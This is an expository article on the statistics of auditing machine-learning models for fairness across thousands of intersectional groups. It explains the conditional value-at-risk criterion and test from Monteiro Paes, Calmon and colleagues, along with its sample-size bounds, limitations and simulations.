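# Flavio Calmon and colleagues on testing fairness across many groups with conditional value-at-risk

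## The problem up to 2023: finding the worst-treated group among thousands

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* is a paper on how to check whether a machine-learning model works equally well for people with every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and other sensitive attributes. Lucas Monteiro Paes, Ananda Theertha Suresh, Alex Beutel, Flavio Calmon and Ahmad Beirami wrote it. Calmon is a professor at Harvard, where Monteiro Paes was his doctoral student from 2021 to 2025; the other three were then at Google. The five posted the paper in December 2023 and later revised it, and the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Information Theory* published it in 2024.

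Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2024) proved that to check whether any single group is badly treated, an auditor needs data on a number of people proportional to the number of groups. The number of groups at least doubles with every attribute added. If the auditor instead measures the average over the worst-off groups, using a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a number of people proportional to the square root of the number of groups can be enough.

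Most research on fair machine learning compares a statistic, such as the rate of positive decisions, across a few groups fixed in advance. This approach is appealing because an auditor can check the criterion from data, without a theory of which people are similar. Another approach requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment, which offers each person a stronger guarantee but needs stronger assumptions about the setting. Comparing a large number of small groups lies between the two, and the shortage of data starts to become a problem there.

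### Gaps and tests

An auditor examines a model that has already been trained. A group is everyone who shares one combination of sensitive attributes, such as Asian women in their thirties. For each person, the auditor records one yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model recommended a loan or wrongly flagged the person as a fraud. Yes is coded as 1 and no as 0. The share of ones in group $g$ is that group's average result, $\mu_g$.

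The auditor also chooses group weights $w_g$, numbers that add up to 1 and say how much each group counts. They may follow the groups' shares of the population, or they may all be equal. The weighted average result is then $\bar{L} = \sum_g w_g \mu_g$, and the fairness gap of a group is its distance from that average:

$$\Delta(g) = |\mu_g - \bar{L}|.$$

Max-gap fairness looks only at the largest $\Delta(g)$ of any group. If it is zero, all groups get the same average result.

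Nobody knows the true $\mu_g$, so the auditor has to decide from a sample. An ε-test distinguishes the case where the largest gap is exactly zero from the case where it is at least some threshold ε, say 0.1. If the gap is strictly between zero and ε, the test may give either answer. This makes the auditor's task easier than it is in practice, but the negative results discussed later hold even for this easier task.

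A test can raise a false alarm about a fair model or miss an unfair one. Its error probability is the average of the rates of these two mistakes. Tossing a coin gives 50%, since the coin is wrong half the time whether or not the model is fair. Always answering "fair" also gives 50%, since it raises no false alarms but misses every violation. A test with a 50% error is therefore no better than guessing without data. The sample complexity of a test is the number of data points it needs to keep the error below a set level, which is 1% in most of the 2024 theorems.

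### Sex, ethnicity and their combination

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so $k$ of them make $2^k$ groups. Ten attributes make 1,024 groups, and twenty make just over a million. Attributes with more than two values, such as ethnicity or age band, create more groups, so $2^k$ is a minimum.

It is tempting to save effort by checking one attribute at a time. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave a small example of how this goes wrong. Suppose that a population divides evenly by race and by sex, with the two independent, and that a classifier gives a positive decision to black men and white women and to nobody else. The rates of positive decisions are then:

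| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor finds no gap between men and women or between black people and white people, but each of the four combined groups has a fairness gap of 0.5, the largest possible when the average is 50%. Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with the drawing of electoral districts. It can happen without a malicious designer, since standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data in their experiments. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that several common methods for making models fairer tend to satisfy the fairness constraint on each attribute separately while leaving substantial violations in the combinations.

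Kearns and colleagues worried mainly about the computing time needed to check the combinations. They proved that searching a rich class of subgroups for a fairness violation is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance without assuming that any rule fits the data well. This task is intractable in the worst case, but common learning algorithms often solve it in practice.

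Kearns and colleagues state in a footnote that $2^d$ groups require on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ samples, so the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues nevertheless cite them for a much larger figure, $|G|/\epsilon^2$ samples for $|G|$ groups. The two figures apply to different questions, because the subgroup criterion of Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 0.3 in a group that makes up a thousandth of the population therefore counts as 0.0003. Foulds (2019), in a talk on competing definitions of fairness, remarked that this criterion "punts on small groups" so that its findings provably generalize beyond the sample.

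If a small group's gap counts in full, every group needs enough people of its own, and the total climbs to about $|G|/\epsilon^2$. (Strictly, getting all the groups' estimates right at once costs a further factor of roughly the logarithm of $|G|$, which the citation leaves out.)

### An earlier limit, for personalized models

Calmon and his students had run into the same shortage a year before the fairness paper. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) studied models that ask for personal attributes to improve their predictions, such as a clinical risk score that takes HIV status into account. Patients who disclose their status expect a more accurate prediction. The paper compares the personalized model with a generic one trained without the attributes, and defines the benefit of personalization as the smallest gain in accuracy that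 any group receives. If this benefit is negative, at least one group would have been better off withholding its attributes.

This happens with ordinary data and models. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a standard dataset of census records, using only three attributes (sex, race and immigration status), which give eight groups. On the 24,720 records set aside for auditing, personalization lowered the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3% but raised it from 21.6% to 24.4% for non-white resident men. For non-white resident women, it lowered the error rate by 1.1 percentage points among the 265 in the training data and raised it by 1.2 points among the 248 in the audit data. Some of that difference may arise because the model was fitted to the training data, but with about 250 people, chance alone could produce either result.

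The test they analysed has to separate "some group loses accuracy" from "every group gains at least ε". With $d = 2^k$ groups and $m$ people in each, they proved that for any test whatever there are populations on which its two error rates add up to at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,(1 + 4\epsilon^2)^{m/2}.$$

The proof compares a population in which no group is harmed with one in which a single group, picked at random, is harmed. More people per group make the second term grow and so lower the bound. For a fixed total, an extra attribute raises the bound in two ways, by doubling $d$ and by halving $m$. Because $m$ is in the exponent, the change from possible to hopeless is abrupt. With one record for each of the 8 billion people on Earth and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 13% for 18 attributes and 97% for 19. For 50,000 records, a common dataset size in medicine, and the same ε, the paper's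 limit is three attributes.

The main text defines the probability of error as the average of the two rates, but the proof by Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues bounds their sum, which is 100% for pure guessing. Halving 97% gives 48.5%, which is still close to a coin toss, so the conclusion about 19 attributes still holds. But the limit of three attributes rests on a cut-off of 50% for the sum, or an average error of 25%, and a test that falls short of that standard may still be much better than guessing.

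The bound is also a worst case over all possible populations, so an auditor who knows something about the data may do better. But the difficulty seems to persist in practice. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) relaxes several of the earlier assumptions and finds that the statistical conditions for confirming a benefit often fail, particularly in classification, even where the measured gains look real.

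In his dissertation, *Epistemic Limits of Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Monteiro Paes (2025) treats the personalization result and the fairness result as parts of one programme. He says a model has an "epistemic limit" when it is impossible to prove that the model has some property, and he establishes such limits by showing that every statistical test for the property fails. He does this for personalization, for fairness across groups, and for telling which of two models is better on average. He also uses each limit constructively. The personalization bound led to a tool for choosing which attributes to include, and the fairness bound led to the CVaR criterion.

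### Why the worst group costs so much data

The fairness bound is Proposition 1 of the 2024 paper. Its core argument compares two cases in which all groups are equally common and carry equal weight. In the first, the model gives a positive outcome to exactly half the people in every group, so every fairness gap is zero. The second is identical except that one group's rate is about ½ + ε. (The exact rate is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\,|G|/(|G|-1)$, because raising one group's rate also raises the overall average slightly, and the group's gap from that average must be ε.) An ε-test for max-gap fairness must distinguish the two cases.

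Only outcomes from the odd group help tell the two worlds apart, because everyone else's outcomes follow the same fair coin in both. Of $n$ people drawn at random, only about $n/|G|$ come from the odd group.

How many useful observations does the auditor need? After $m$ tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically strays from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt{m})$. With 25 tosses that is 0.1, as large as the gap in question when ε = 0.1; with 100 tosses it is 0.05, and the gap starts to show. In general the number is of the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. Setting $n/|G|$ equal to $1/\epsilon^2$ gives

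$$n \approx \frac{|G|}{\epsilon^2}.$$

If ε = 0.1 and we ignore constants, testing ten attributes requires about 100,000 people, and testing twenty requires about 100 million. Finding a gap in a group that is rarer than the others requires even more.

The formal proof replaces "tell apart" with a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the Hellinger distance. For a single random person, the squared distance between the two worlds is at most $4\epsilon^2/|G|$, which is tiny when there are many groups. The distance has a convenient rule for combining independent draws, and from it the authors get the distance after $n$ people. Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics, then ties distance to error: if two distributions are close, no procedure can have low error on both. The outcome is

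$$2P_{\text{error}} \ge 1 - \left[2\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon^2}{|G|}\right)^{n}\right)\right]^{1/2}.$$

Any test that keeps the error at 1% needs $n$ to grow at least in proportion to $|G|/\epsilon^2$. The written proof covers gaps in error rates (equal opportunity), and the same argument applies to gaps in the rate of positive decisions (statistical parity).

Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues rearranged the inequality to find how many groups a given dataset can support. They allowed an error of 45%, which is barely better than guessing. With 50,000 people and ε = 0.1, no test meets even that standard once there are more than about $2^{17.6}$ groups, or roughly 200,000, and eighteen yes-or-no attributes define more groups than that.

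The figure is a generous upper limit. At 200,000 groups, a sample of 50,000 contains on average a quarter of a person from the group that is treated differently. The two-world argument also assumes the auditor knows in advance which group to suspect, whereas real auditors must search all the groups, and every fairly treated one could raise a false alarm. The personalization proof covers this case because it picks the harmed group at random. Its two populations reduce to the same coin tosses, so its formula also applies here if the sample is spread evenly over the groups. With 50,000 people, ε = 0.1 and 1,024 groups, each group has about 48 people, and the two error rates add up to at least 92%, an average of at least 46%. By that calculation, ten attributes rather than eighteen are enough to defeat a max-gap audit of this size.

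## The 2023 proposal: averaging over the worst-off groups

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* eases the shortage of data by replacing the largest fairness gap with a less demanding measure, the average gap over a set of worst-off groups that together carry a fixed share of the weight. If that share is a tenth, a moderate sample will include plenty of people from the set, even if it includes nobody from many of the groups.

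### A measure from finance

Suppose an investor records a portfolio's losses over 100 trading days. The value-at-risk at level 0.95 is the loss that the portfolio exceeds on only five of those days. The CVaR at the same level is the average loss over those five days. Two portfolios can have the same value-at-risk but very different CVaRs if one loses slightly more than that amount on its five worst days and the other loses far more.

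Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, turned the measure into a practical tool. It already had several names, including mean excess loss and tail VaR, and was gaining ground in insurance, but value-at-risk was much more popular in finance. Value-at-risk has awkward properties, though. Merging two portfolios can produce a value-at-risk larger than the sum of the separate ones, as if diversifying added risk. It is also hard to minimise, because a search can get stuck at a mix of investments that is only locally the best. CVaR avoids both problems. For a random loss $Z$ and a level α, Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that

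$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\rho}\left\{\rho + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\rho,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The minimum occurs when ρ equals the value-at-risk, so one calculation gives both the value-at-risk and the conditional value-at-risk. If the loss is a convex function of the portfolio, the expression is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. The 1999 proof assumes that losses vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) drops that assumption, which matters for fairness because a finite list of groups has only finitely many gaps.

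### From training to testing

In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) applied CVaR to groups instead of trading days. They computed a model's average loss for each group, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, and trained the model to minimize the CVaR of these losses. For a fixed ρ in the formula above, training ignores every group whose loss is below ρ and tries to reduce the losses of the others. As α approaches 1, only the group with the highest loss matters, which Williamson and Menon link to John Rawls's maximin principle. As α approaches 0, the objective becomes the average loss over groups. They link the equally weighted average to the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who might turn out to be a member of any group.

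They chose CVaR from a wider family of measures that satisfy seven axioms. One axiom is convexity. Without it, splitting the population into finer groups could by itself make a model look fairer.

In small experiments, they trained linear classifiers on a synthetic dataset and on a set of census records with gender as the sensitive attribute. Raising α made the models fairer but less accurate. The census experiment had only two groups, so it doesn't show how the method would perform with thousands. Training also requires computing each group's average loss from its own members, so small groups would still have too little data.

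Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues credit Williamson and Menon with the definition of CVaR fairness. They add a statistical test for an auditor who has a finished model but data on too few people to measure every group. They also present the criterion as a relaxation of max-gap fairness that lets an auditor choose how much strictness to give up.

### Ten groups, one of them badly treated

Write $\Delta(g)$ for the fairness gap of group $g$ and $w_g$ for its weight, as before. CVaR fairness at level α is

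$$F_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\;\max_{Q\,:\,\sum_{g\in Q} w_g \le 1-\alpha}\;\sum_{g \in Q} w_g\,\Delta(g).$$

Here $Q$ is any set of groups with a combined weight of at most $1-\alpha$. The maximum is the largest weighted total of gaps for any such set, and dividing by $1-\alpha$ turns this total into an average.

Suppose there are ten groups of equal weight and the outcome is an error by the model. Nine groups have an error rate of 0.10 and one has a rate of 0.30. The average is 0.12, so the nine groups each have a gap of 0.02 and the tenth has a gap of 0.18.

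| α | Groups in the average | CVaR fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | The odd group and one other | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | The odd group alone | 0.18 |

At α = 0, CVaR fairness is the average gap. With $|G|$ equally weighted groups, setting α to $1 - 1/|G|$ limits the average to the one group with the largest gap, so CVaR fairness equals that gap, as in the row for 0.9. With unequal weights, the α that recovers the largest gap is one minus the weight of the group that has it, so an auditor cannot know this α before finding the group.

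In this example, the formula gives zero for any α above 0.9, so raising α further does not make the criterion stricter. At α = 0.95, $Q$ may have a weight of at most 0.05, but each group weighs 0.1, so no group fits. The financial version of CVaR and Williamson and Menon's formula avoid this problem by counting part of a group when a whole one does not fit. The theorems about the test exclude this case by assuming that no group weighs more than $1-\alpha$.

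Because the gaps are absolute values, the "worst-off" groups are those furthest from the average in either direction. If the rates are swapped, so that nine groups have an error rate of 0.30 and one has a rate of 0.10, the gaps stay the same and CVaR fairness at α = 0.9 is again 0.18, although the group with the largest gap is now the best treated. Williamson and Menon's deviation measure counts only how far the highest losses lie above the mean. Applied to error rates at the same α, it would fall from 0.18 to 0.02 after the swap.

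CVaR fairness cannot exceed the largest gap, because it is an average of gaps. If it is at least 0.1, some group must therefore have a gap of at least 0.1. But a group can also have a gap that large when CVaR fairness is below 0.1. At α = 0, CVaR fairness is 0.036 in the example, although one group has a gap of 0.18.

Averaging over groups does not bring back fairness gerrymandering, because the groups are already combinations of attributes. In the earlier example with race and sex, all four groups have gaps of 0.5, so CVaR fairness is 0.5 even at α = 0.

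### A test built from pairs of people

Estimating CVaR fairness directly could still take a great deal of data, since the auditor would have to work out which groups belong in the tail. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues avoid this by estimating the between-group variance,

$$V = \sum_g w_g\,\Delta(g)^2 = \sum_g w_g\,\mu_g^2 - \bar{L}^2,$$

with $\mu_g$ and $\bar{L}$ as before. In the example, the weighted average of the squared error rates is 0.018 and the square of the overall average is 0.0144, so $V$ is 0.0036.

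The link between $V$ and CVaR fairness is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which in this setting says that the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Let $Q$ be the set of worst-off groups that the definition picks out. Then

$$(1-\alpha)\,F_\alpha^2 \;\le\; \sum_{g\in Q} w_g\,\Delta(g)^2 \;\le\; V.$$

The second step only adds the squared gaps of the remaining groups, which cannot be negative. In the example with α = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.002, the middle is 0.00328 and $V$ is 0.0036.

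So if CVaR fairness is at least ε, the variance is at least $(1-\alpha)\epsilon^2$. If every group gets the same average result, the variance is zero. The test puts its threshold halfway between the two:

1. The auditor chooses the weights, α and ε, and collects outcomes for some number of people from each group. For many groups that number may be zero.
2. From these outcomes the auditor estimates the overall average $\bar{L}$ and squares the estimate.
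3. The auditor also estimates the weighted average of the groups' squared results, using only groups with at least two people in the sample.
4. Subtracting the square from step 2 gives an estimate of $V$. If it is at least $(1-\alpha)\epsilon^2/2$, the auditor reports a violation, and otherwise reports that there is no gap.

Step 3 requires the most care. Suppose the sample contains two people from one of the ordinary groups, whose true error rate is 0.10, so the quantity to estimate is 0.10², or 0.01. Squaring the share of errors among the two people gives 0.055 on average, because chance variation in a small sample inflates the square. Multiplying the two outcomes together gives the correct value on average, because the product is 1 only if the model made an error on both people, which happens with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

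Each product is either 0 or 1, so it is nearly useless as an estimate for a single group. But the auditor needs only the weighted average over groups, and across hundreds of groups the chance errors largely cancel. For a group with more than two people, the auditor uses the share of pairs in which both outcomes are 1. If the group has $M_g$ people, $S_g$ of whom have outcome 1, that share is $S_g(S_g-1)/\big(M_g(M_g-1)\big)$.

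A group with one person or none has no pairs and adds nothing to this part of the estimate. To make up for the missing groups, the auditor divides each contribution by the probability of drawing at least two people from that group. If that probability is one in ten, the group counts ten times over when it does appear. A similar correction goes into the estimate of $\bar{L}$, for which one person per group is enough. The full estimator is

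$$\hat{F} = \sum_g \frac{w_g}{\Pr(M_g \ge 2)}\cdot\frac{S_g(S_g-1)}{M_g(M_g-1)} \;-\; \left(\sum_g \frac{w_g}{\Pr(M_g\ge 1)}\cdot\frac{S_g}{M_g}\right)^{2},$$

with zero in place of any fraction that has no data.

For α = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.001. The true variance in the ten-group example is 0.0036, so an auditor with a good enough sample will report a violation. At α = 0, the threshold rises to 0.005, so the same model passes.

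The level α affects only the threshold, not the data or the estimate. In practice, then, the auditor tests the between-group variance, and α and ε together determine how much variance to tolerate. With at least twenty equal groups, α = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.95, ε = 0.2 describe different violations but produce the same verdict on every dataset, because both give a threshold of 0.001.

An alarm from the test also doesn't prove that CVaR fairness is at least ε. Suppose half the groups have an error rate of 0.46 and the other half 0.54, so every gap is 0.04 and the variance is 0.0016. With the threshold at 0.001, an auditor with accurate estimates reports that CVaR fairness is at least 0.1, even though no gap exceeds 0.04. The definition of an ε-test permits this, because the test may give either answer when the true CVaR fairness lies between zero and ε. At these settings, even with a perfect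 estimate of the variance, an alarm guarantees only that some group has a gap of at least 0.032 (the square root of 0.001).

An alarm also doesn't identify the disadvantaged group. The test produces one number for the whole population, and two people from each group are far too few to show which group raised that number. To find out, an auditor must collect more data from the suspected groups.

### What a passing model can hide

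Because of this relaxation, CVaR fairness can be low even when the model fails one group completely. For example, ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups. If the groups have equal weight and α = 0.9, the average covers 102 of them. If the model fails one group completely and serves all the others perfectly, that group's gap is close to 1, but CVaR fairness is only about 0.01. For CVaR fairness to reach 0.1, about 21 groups must have gaps of 0.5 (ignoring the small gaps that appear in all the other groups when the average shifts).

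The test can be somewhat stricter than the criterion here. If the model fails one group completely, the between-group variance is about 0.00098, above the threshold of 0.0005 for α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, so an auditor with unlimited data would flag the model. An auditor with 500 people drawn evenly at random would have only about a 9% chance of getting at least two from that group, and otherwise the model passes. If the group's gap is below about 0.7, the variance stays under the threshold and the model passes even with unlimited data.

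How much this matters depends on how harms are spread. If a model treats people badly when they share a particular combination of five of the ten attributes, the harm covers 32 of the 1,024 groups, and gaps of 0.5 in all of them put CVaR fairness well above 0.1. If the harm depends on six attributes, it covers 16 groups and CVaR fairness stays below 0.1. The relaxation therefore misses little if unfair treatment follows broad patterns. But Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues motivate their work with the argument from intersectionality that every combination of attributes has its own sources of discrimination. If that is right, an auditor should expect to find harms confined to one or two groups.

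Calmon and colleagues warn in their closing discussion that moving to CVaR fairness could mean overlooking gaps in "uniquely rare and unsampled groups", and they advise practitioners to choose α responsibly. They believe such oversights should be rare in practice, but they offer no real-world data to support this and leave the question to future work.

They also reply that α can be tuned, which is true but helps less than it seems to. If only one of 1,024 equal groups has a gap, and that gap is 0.5, α has to be about 0.995 for CVaR fairness to reach about 0.1, so that the average covers only five groups. The threshold is then a twentieth of its value at α = 0.9, and the auditor needs a much more precise estimate of the variance to use it. They themselves say that α should be a constant that does not depend on the number of groups, and they concede that their test may need more data than a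 max-gap test when α is close to 1.

An auditor can also protect a small group by giving it more weight. At α = 0.9, a group with a gap of 0.5 brings CVaR fairness to 0.1 by itself if it carries 2% of the weight, about twenty times an equal share. But the auditor has to know in advance which group to suspect.

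## How many samples the test needs, in proofs and simulations

The test uses pairs of people in the same group to detect differences between groups, so the number of samples it needs depends on how soon such pairs turn up. This is the birthday problem. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though 23 is far below 365, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching.

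If an auditor draws $n$ people at random from $|G|$ equally common groups, the expected number of same-group pairs is about $n^2/(2|G|)$. With 1,024 groups, 100 people contain about five such pairs and 300 people contain about 44. The first pairs appear when $n$ is near $\sqrt{|G|}$, or 32 here, long before the auditor has sampled someone from every group.

A handful of pairs isn't enough, though. The test has to detect a between-group variance as small as $(1-\alpha)\epsilon^2$, and each pair contributes only a 0 or a 1. Averaging $N$ such numbers leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the auditor needs about $1/((1-\alpha)^2\epsilon^4)$ pairs. Setting $n^2/(2|G|)$ equal to that number and dropping the constant gives

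$$n \approx \frac{\sqrt{|G|}}{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The test also subtracts the square of the overall average. Estimating this average precisely enough takes about $1/((1-\alpha)^2\epsilon^4)$ people, however many groups there are.

### Weighted sampling

The formal result has the same two parts. In weighted sampling, the auditor draws people independently, and group $g$ comes up at a rate $v_g$ that the auditor may choose. The rate need not equal the group's weight $w_g$. Theorem 1 of Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues bounds the error probability, for some constant $C$, by

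$$P_{\text{error}} \le \frac{C}{(1-\alpha)^2\epsilon^4}\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g \frac{w_g^2}{v_g^2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_g\frac{w_g^2}{v_g}\right].$$

The first sum reflects the shortage of pairs and the second the uncertainty about the overall average. The proof works out how much the estimate varies from sample to sample and then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a given variance strays far from its mean. Corollary 1 turns the bound into a sample size for an error of 1%:

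$$n = O\left(\frac{\big(\sum_g w_g^2/v_g^2\big)^{1/2}}{\epsilon^2(1-\alpha)} + \frac{\sum_g w_g^2/v_g}{\epsilon^4(1-\alpha)^2}\right).$$

If the auditor samples each group at a rate equal to its weight, the numerators are $\sqrt{|G|}$ and 1. Rates proportional to $w_g^{2/3}$ minimize the first numerator. These rates over-sample small groups relative to their weights, but still take fewer people from them than from large groups. For example, a group with an eighth of another's weight gets a quarter as many people.

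As the number of groups grows with α and ε fixed, the first term eventually dominates, but the number of groups can have to be very large. With equal groups, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, and ignoring constants, the first term is $1{,}000\sqrt{|G|}$ and the second is a million, so the second is larger until there are about a million groups, or twenty yes-or-no attributes. With ten attributes, or 1,024 groups, the two terms add up to just over a million people, about ten times the $|G|/\epsilon^2$ that governs max-gap fairness. The theorem by itself therefore doesn't show that the CVaR test needs fewer samples at ten attributes.

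### When some groups are rare

The best sampling rates bring in a quantity from information theory. The Rényi entropy of order ρ measures, in bits, how evenly the weights are spread:

$$H_\rho(w) = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\log_2\sum_g w_g^{\rho}.$$

Equal weights give $\log_2|G|$ for every ρ, and uneven weights give less for any ρ above zero. With sampling rates proportional to $w_g^{2/3}$, the first numerator in Corollary 1 becomes

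$$\Big(\sum_g w_g^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2} = 2^{H_{2/3}(w)/2}.$$

Suppose there are ten independent attributes, each present in 5% of people, and each group's weight is its share of the population. The sum inside the brackets is $(0.05^{2/3}+0.95^{2/3})^{10}$, or about 2.64, and raising it to the power 3/2 gives 4.3.

| Criterion, weights and sampling | Factor that depends on the groups |
|---|---|
| Max-gap fairness, equal groups | 1,024 |
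| CVaR fairness, equal groups | 32 |
| CVaR fairness, 5% attributes, rates equal to weights | 32 |
| CVaR fairness, 5% attributes, rates proportional to $w_g^{2/3}$ | 4.3 |

The last figure is low because most of the groups have very little weight. About 60% of people have none of the ten attributes. The 638 groups defined by five or more attributes together have 0.006% of the weight, so a model could treat all of them unfairly with almost no effect on CVaR fairness. If the auditor weights all groups equally instead, the factor returns to 32.

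The written proof doesn't quite cover this example. It bounds the chance of drawing two people from a group with a formula that holds only if the sample contains, on average, no more than one person from that group. The best rates take 27% of the sample from the largest group, so the formula fails once the sample reaches four people. The theorem still holds, because a group's estimate becomes more precise as more of its members are sampled, and a variance calculation that uses this fact gives the same two terms. The largest group also has a weight above $1-\alpha$ when α = 0.9, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. One such group is not a problem, because if every other group is exactly at the average, it must be too.

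The factor $(\sum_g w_g^{2/3})^{3/2}$, called the 2/3-norm, had already appeared in a related problem. In *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, Valiant and Valiant asked how many draws from an unknown distribution it takes to tell whether it equals a known distribution $p$ or differs from it by at least ε in total. In their example, a website owner has a detailed record of past visitors' addresses and wants to know whether the mix has changed. Outside some pathological cases, the number of draws needed is of order $\|p\|_{2/3}/\epsilon^2$. For $n$ possible addresses, the norm is at most $\sqrt{n}$, which it reaches only if all are equally likely.

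The website owner cannot choose who visits, so Valiant and Valiant use the exponent 2/3 in the test statistic, dividing each address's contribution by $p_i^{2/3}$. The fairness auditor uses the exponent to set the sampling rates. Valiant and Valiant also proved that no test can do substantially better, whether or not the distribution is even. The fairness paper has no such proof for uneven weights.

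### Two people from each chosen group

In a random sample, most people are the only one drawn from their group. Attribute-specific sampling avoids this. The auditor picks groups at random, with probability proportional to their weights, and then draws a fixed number of people from each. In Theorem 2 that number is two, so $n$ people come from about $n/2$ groups. With 1,024 equal groups, 100 people give 50 pairs instead of about five.

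The number of pairs is therefore about $n/2$ however many groups there are, and $|G|$ drops out of the sample size:

$$n = O\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^4(1-\alpha)^2}\right).$$

But the auditor must be able to find two people from whichever group is picked. If the auditor doesn't know people's attributes in advance, finding two members of a group that makes up a thousandth of the population requires screening about 2,000 people. The scheme suits an auditor who already has a large file of people with known attributes and whose main expense is obtaining each person's outcome.

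The theorem also requires that no group's weight exceed a small multiple of $\epsilon^4$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\epsilon^4$ is 0.0001, so if the multiple is below one, there must be more than 10,000 groups, and ten yes-or-no attributes define only 1,024. This condition ensures that the auditor doesn't run out of groups to pick, since $n$ people in pairs need $n/2$ different groups.

The proof bounds the error by $256/((1-\alpha)^2\epsilon^4 n)$. For ε = 0.1, α = 0.9 and an error of 1%, this gives $n$ = 2.6 × 10¹⁰. With two people drawn from each group, the test would need about 13 billion groups, more than the number of people on Earth, so the guarantee is far from practical. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is usually very cautious, so a sharper analysis would lower the number, perhaps by a lot.

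### A limit on every test

Could a cleverer test with independent draws avoid the square root? For equal weights, Theorem 3 rules this out. Any test with an error below 1% needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\alpha^2\sqrt{|G|}}{(1-\alpha)^{1/2}\,\epsilon^2}$$

people. The proof again compares a fair world with an unfair one, but this time the unfair world is random. The authors fix a set of groups that carries a share $1-\alpha$ of the weight and toss a coin for each group in it, setting its rate to $\tfrac12+\epsilon/\alpha$ or $\tfrac12-\epsilon/\alpha$.

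An auditor who has sampled only one person from such a group learns nothing from the outcome. The group's rate is as likely to be high as low, so the outcome is 1 with probability one half, as in the fair world. The auditor needs a second person from the same group, because two members' outcomes match slightly more often when the group's rate is high or low than when the group is fair. The number of same-group pairs therefore limits every test, including the one that Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues chose.

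This argument also shows that the square root applies at α = 0, where CVaR fairness is the average gap over all groups. Elsewhere in their paper, they incorrectly state that about $1/\epsilon^2$ people are enough in this case, regardless of the number of groups. Suppose a coin toss sets each group's rate to 0.4 or 0.6. The average gap is about 0.1, but the sample looks exactly like one from a fair model until it includes two people from the same group.

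The lower bound matches the upper bound in Corollary 1 in its dependence on $|G|$ but not on α. Ignoring the $\alpha^2$, the first term of the upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, which is about 3 at α = 0.9 and 10 at α = 0.99. The lower bound has no term matching the second term of the upper bound, so a better test might not need those extra samples.

The construction works only if ε is at most α/2, since a rate must lie between 0 and 1. This restriction matters little for an auditor who wants a strict test and a small ε. The printed condition, $\epsilon \le \alpha|G|^{1/3}/4$, is looser when there are many groups because of an algebra error; $|G|$ should cancel.

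The restriction to equal weights matters more. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues write that their upper and lower bounds together give the Rényi entropy of order 2/3 an operational meaning, as the logarithm of the number of samples needed. But with equal weights, Rényi entropies of all orders are equal, so the lower bound fits order 1/2 or order 2 just as well. (Even with equal weights, the number of samples grows as $2^{H/2}$, so its logarithm is half the entropy plus a term for α and ε.) The result for identity testing makes 2/3 a plausible guess for uneven weights too, but a proof would have to account for an auditor who can choose the sampling rates.

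### Simulations with 512 and 1,024 groups

All the experiments use synthetic data. Calmon and colleagues gave a randomly chosen fifth of the groups a rate of 0.05 and the rest a rate of 0.5. They controlled how even the weights were through $p$, the probability that a person has any given attribute. At $p$ = 0.5 all groups are equally common, and at $p$ = 0.05 a few groups dominate.

These gaps are large. With equal weights, the overall average is 0.41, and the worst-off fifth have gaps of 0.36. The between-group variance is 0.032, while a test for ε = 0.1 at α = 0.9 has to detect a variance of 0.001.

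In the first experiment, with 512 groups and $p$ = 0.2, the error probability rose with α, most sharply under attribute-specific sampling. With only 256 people, α made little difference because the small sample already caused most of the errors. Calmon and colleagues set ε to 0.4 times the true CVaR fairness, which a real auditor would not know.

The other experiments used 1,024 groups and compared three ways of sampling for the CVaR test with a baseline test for max-gap fairness. The authors varied each test's threshold and plotted the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. The area under the resulting curve is 0 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing.

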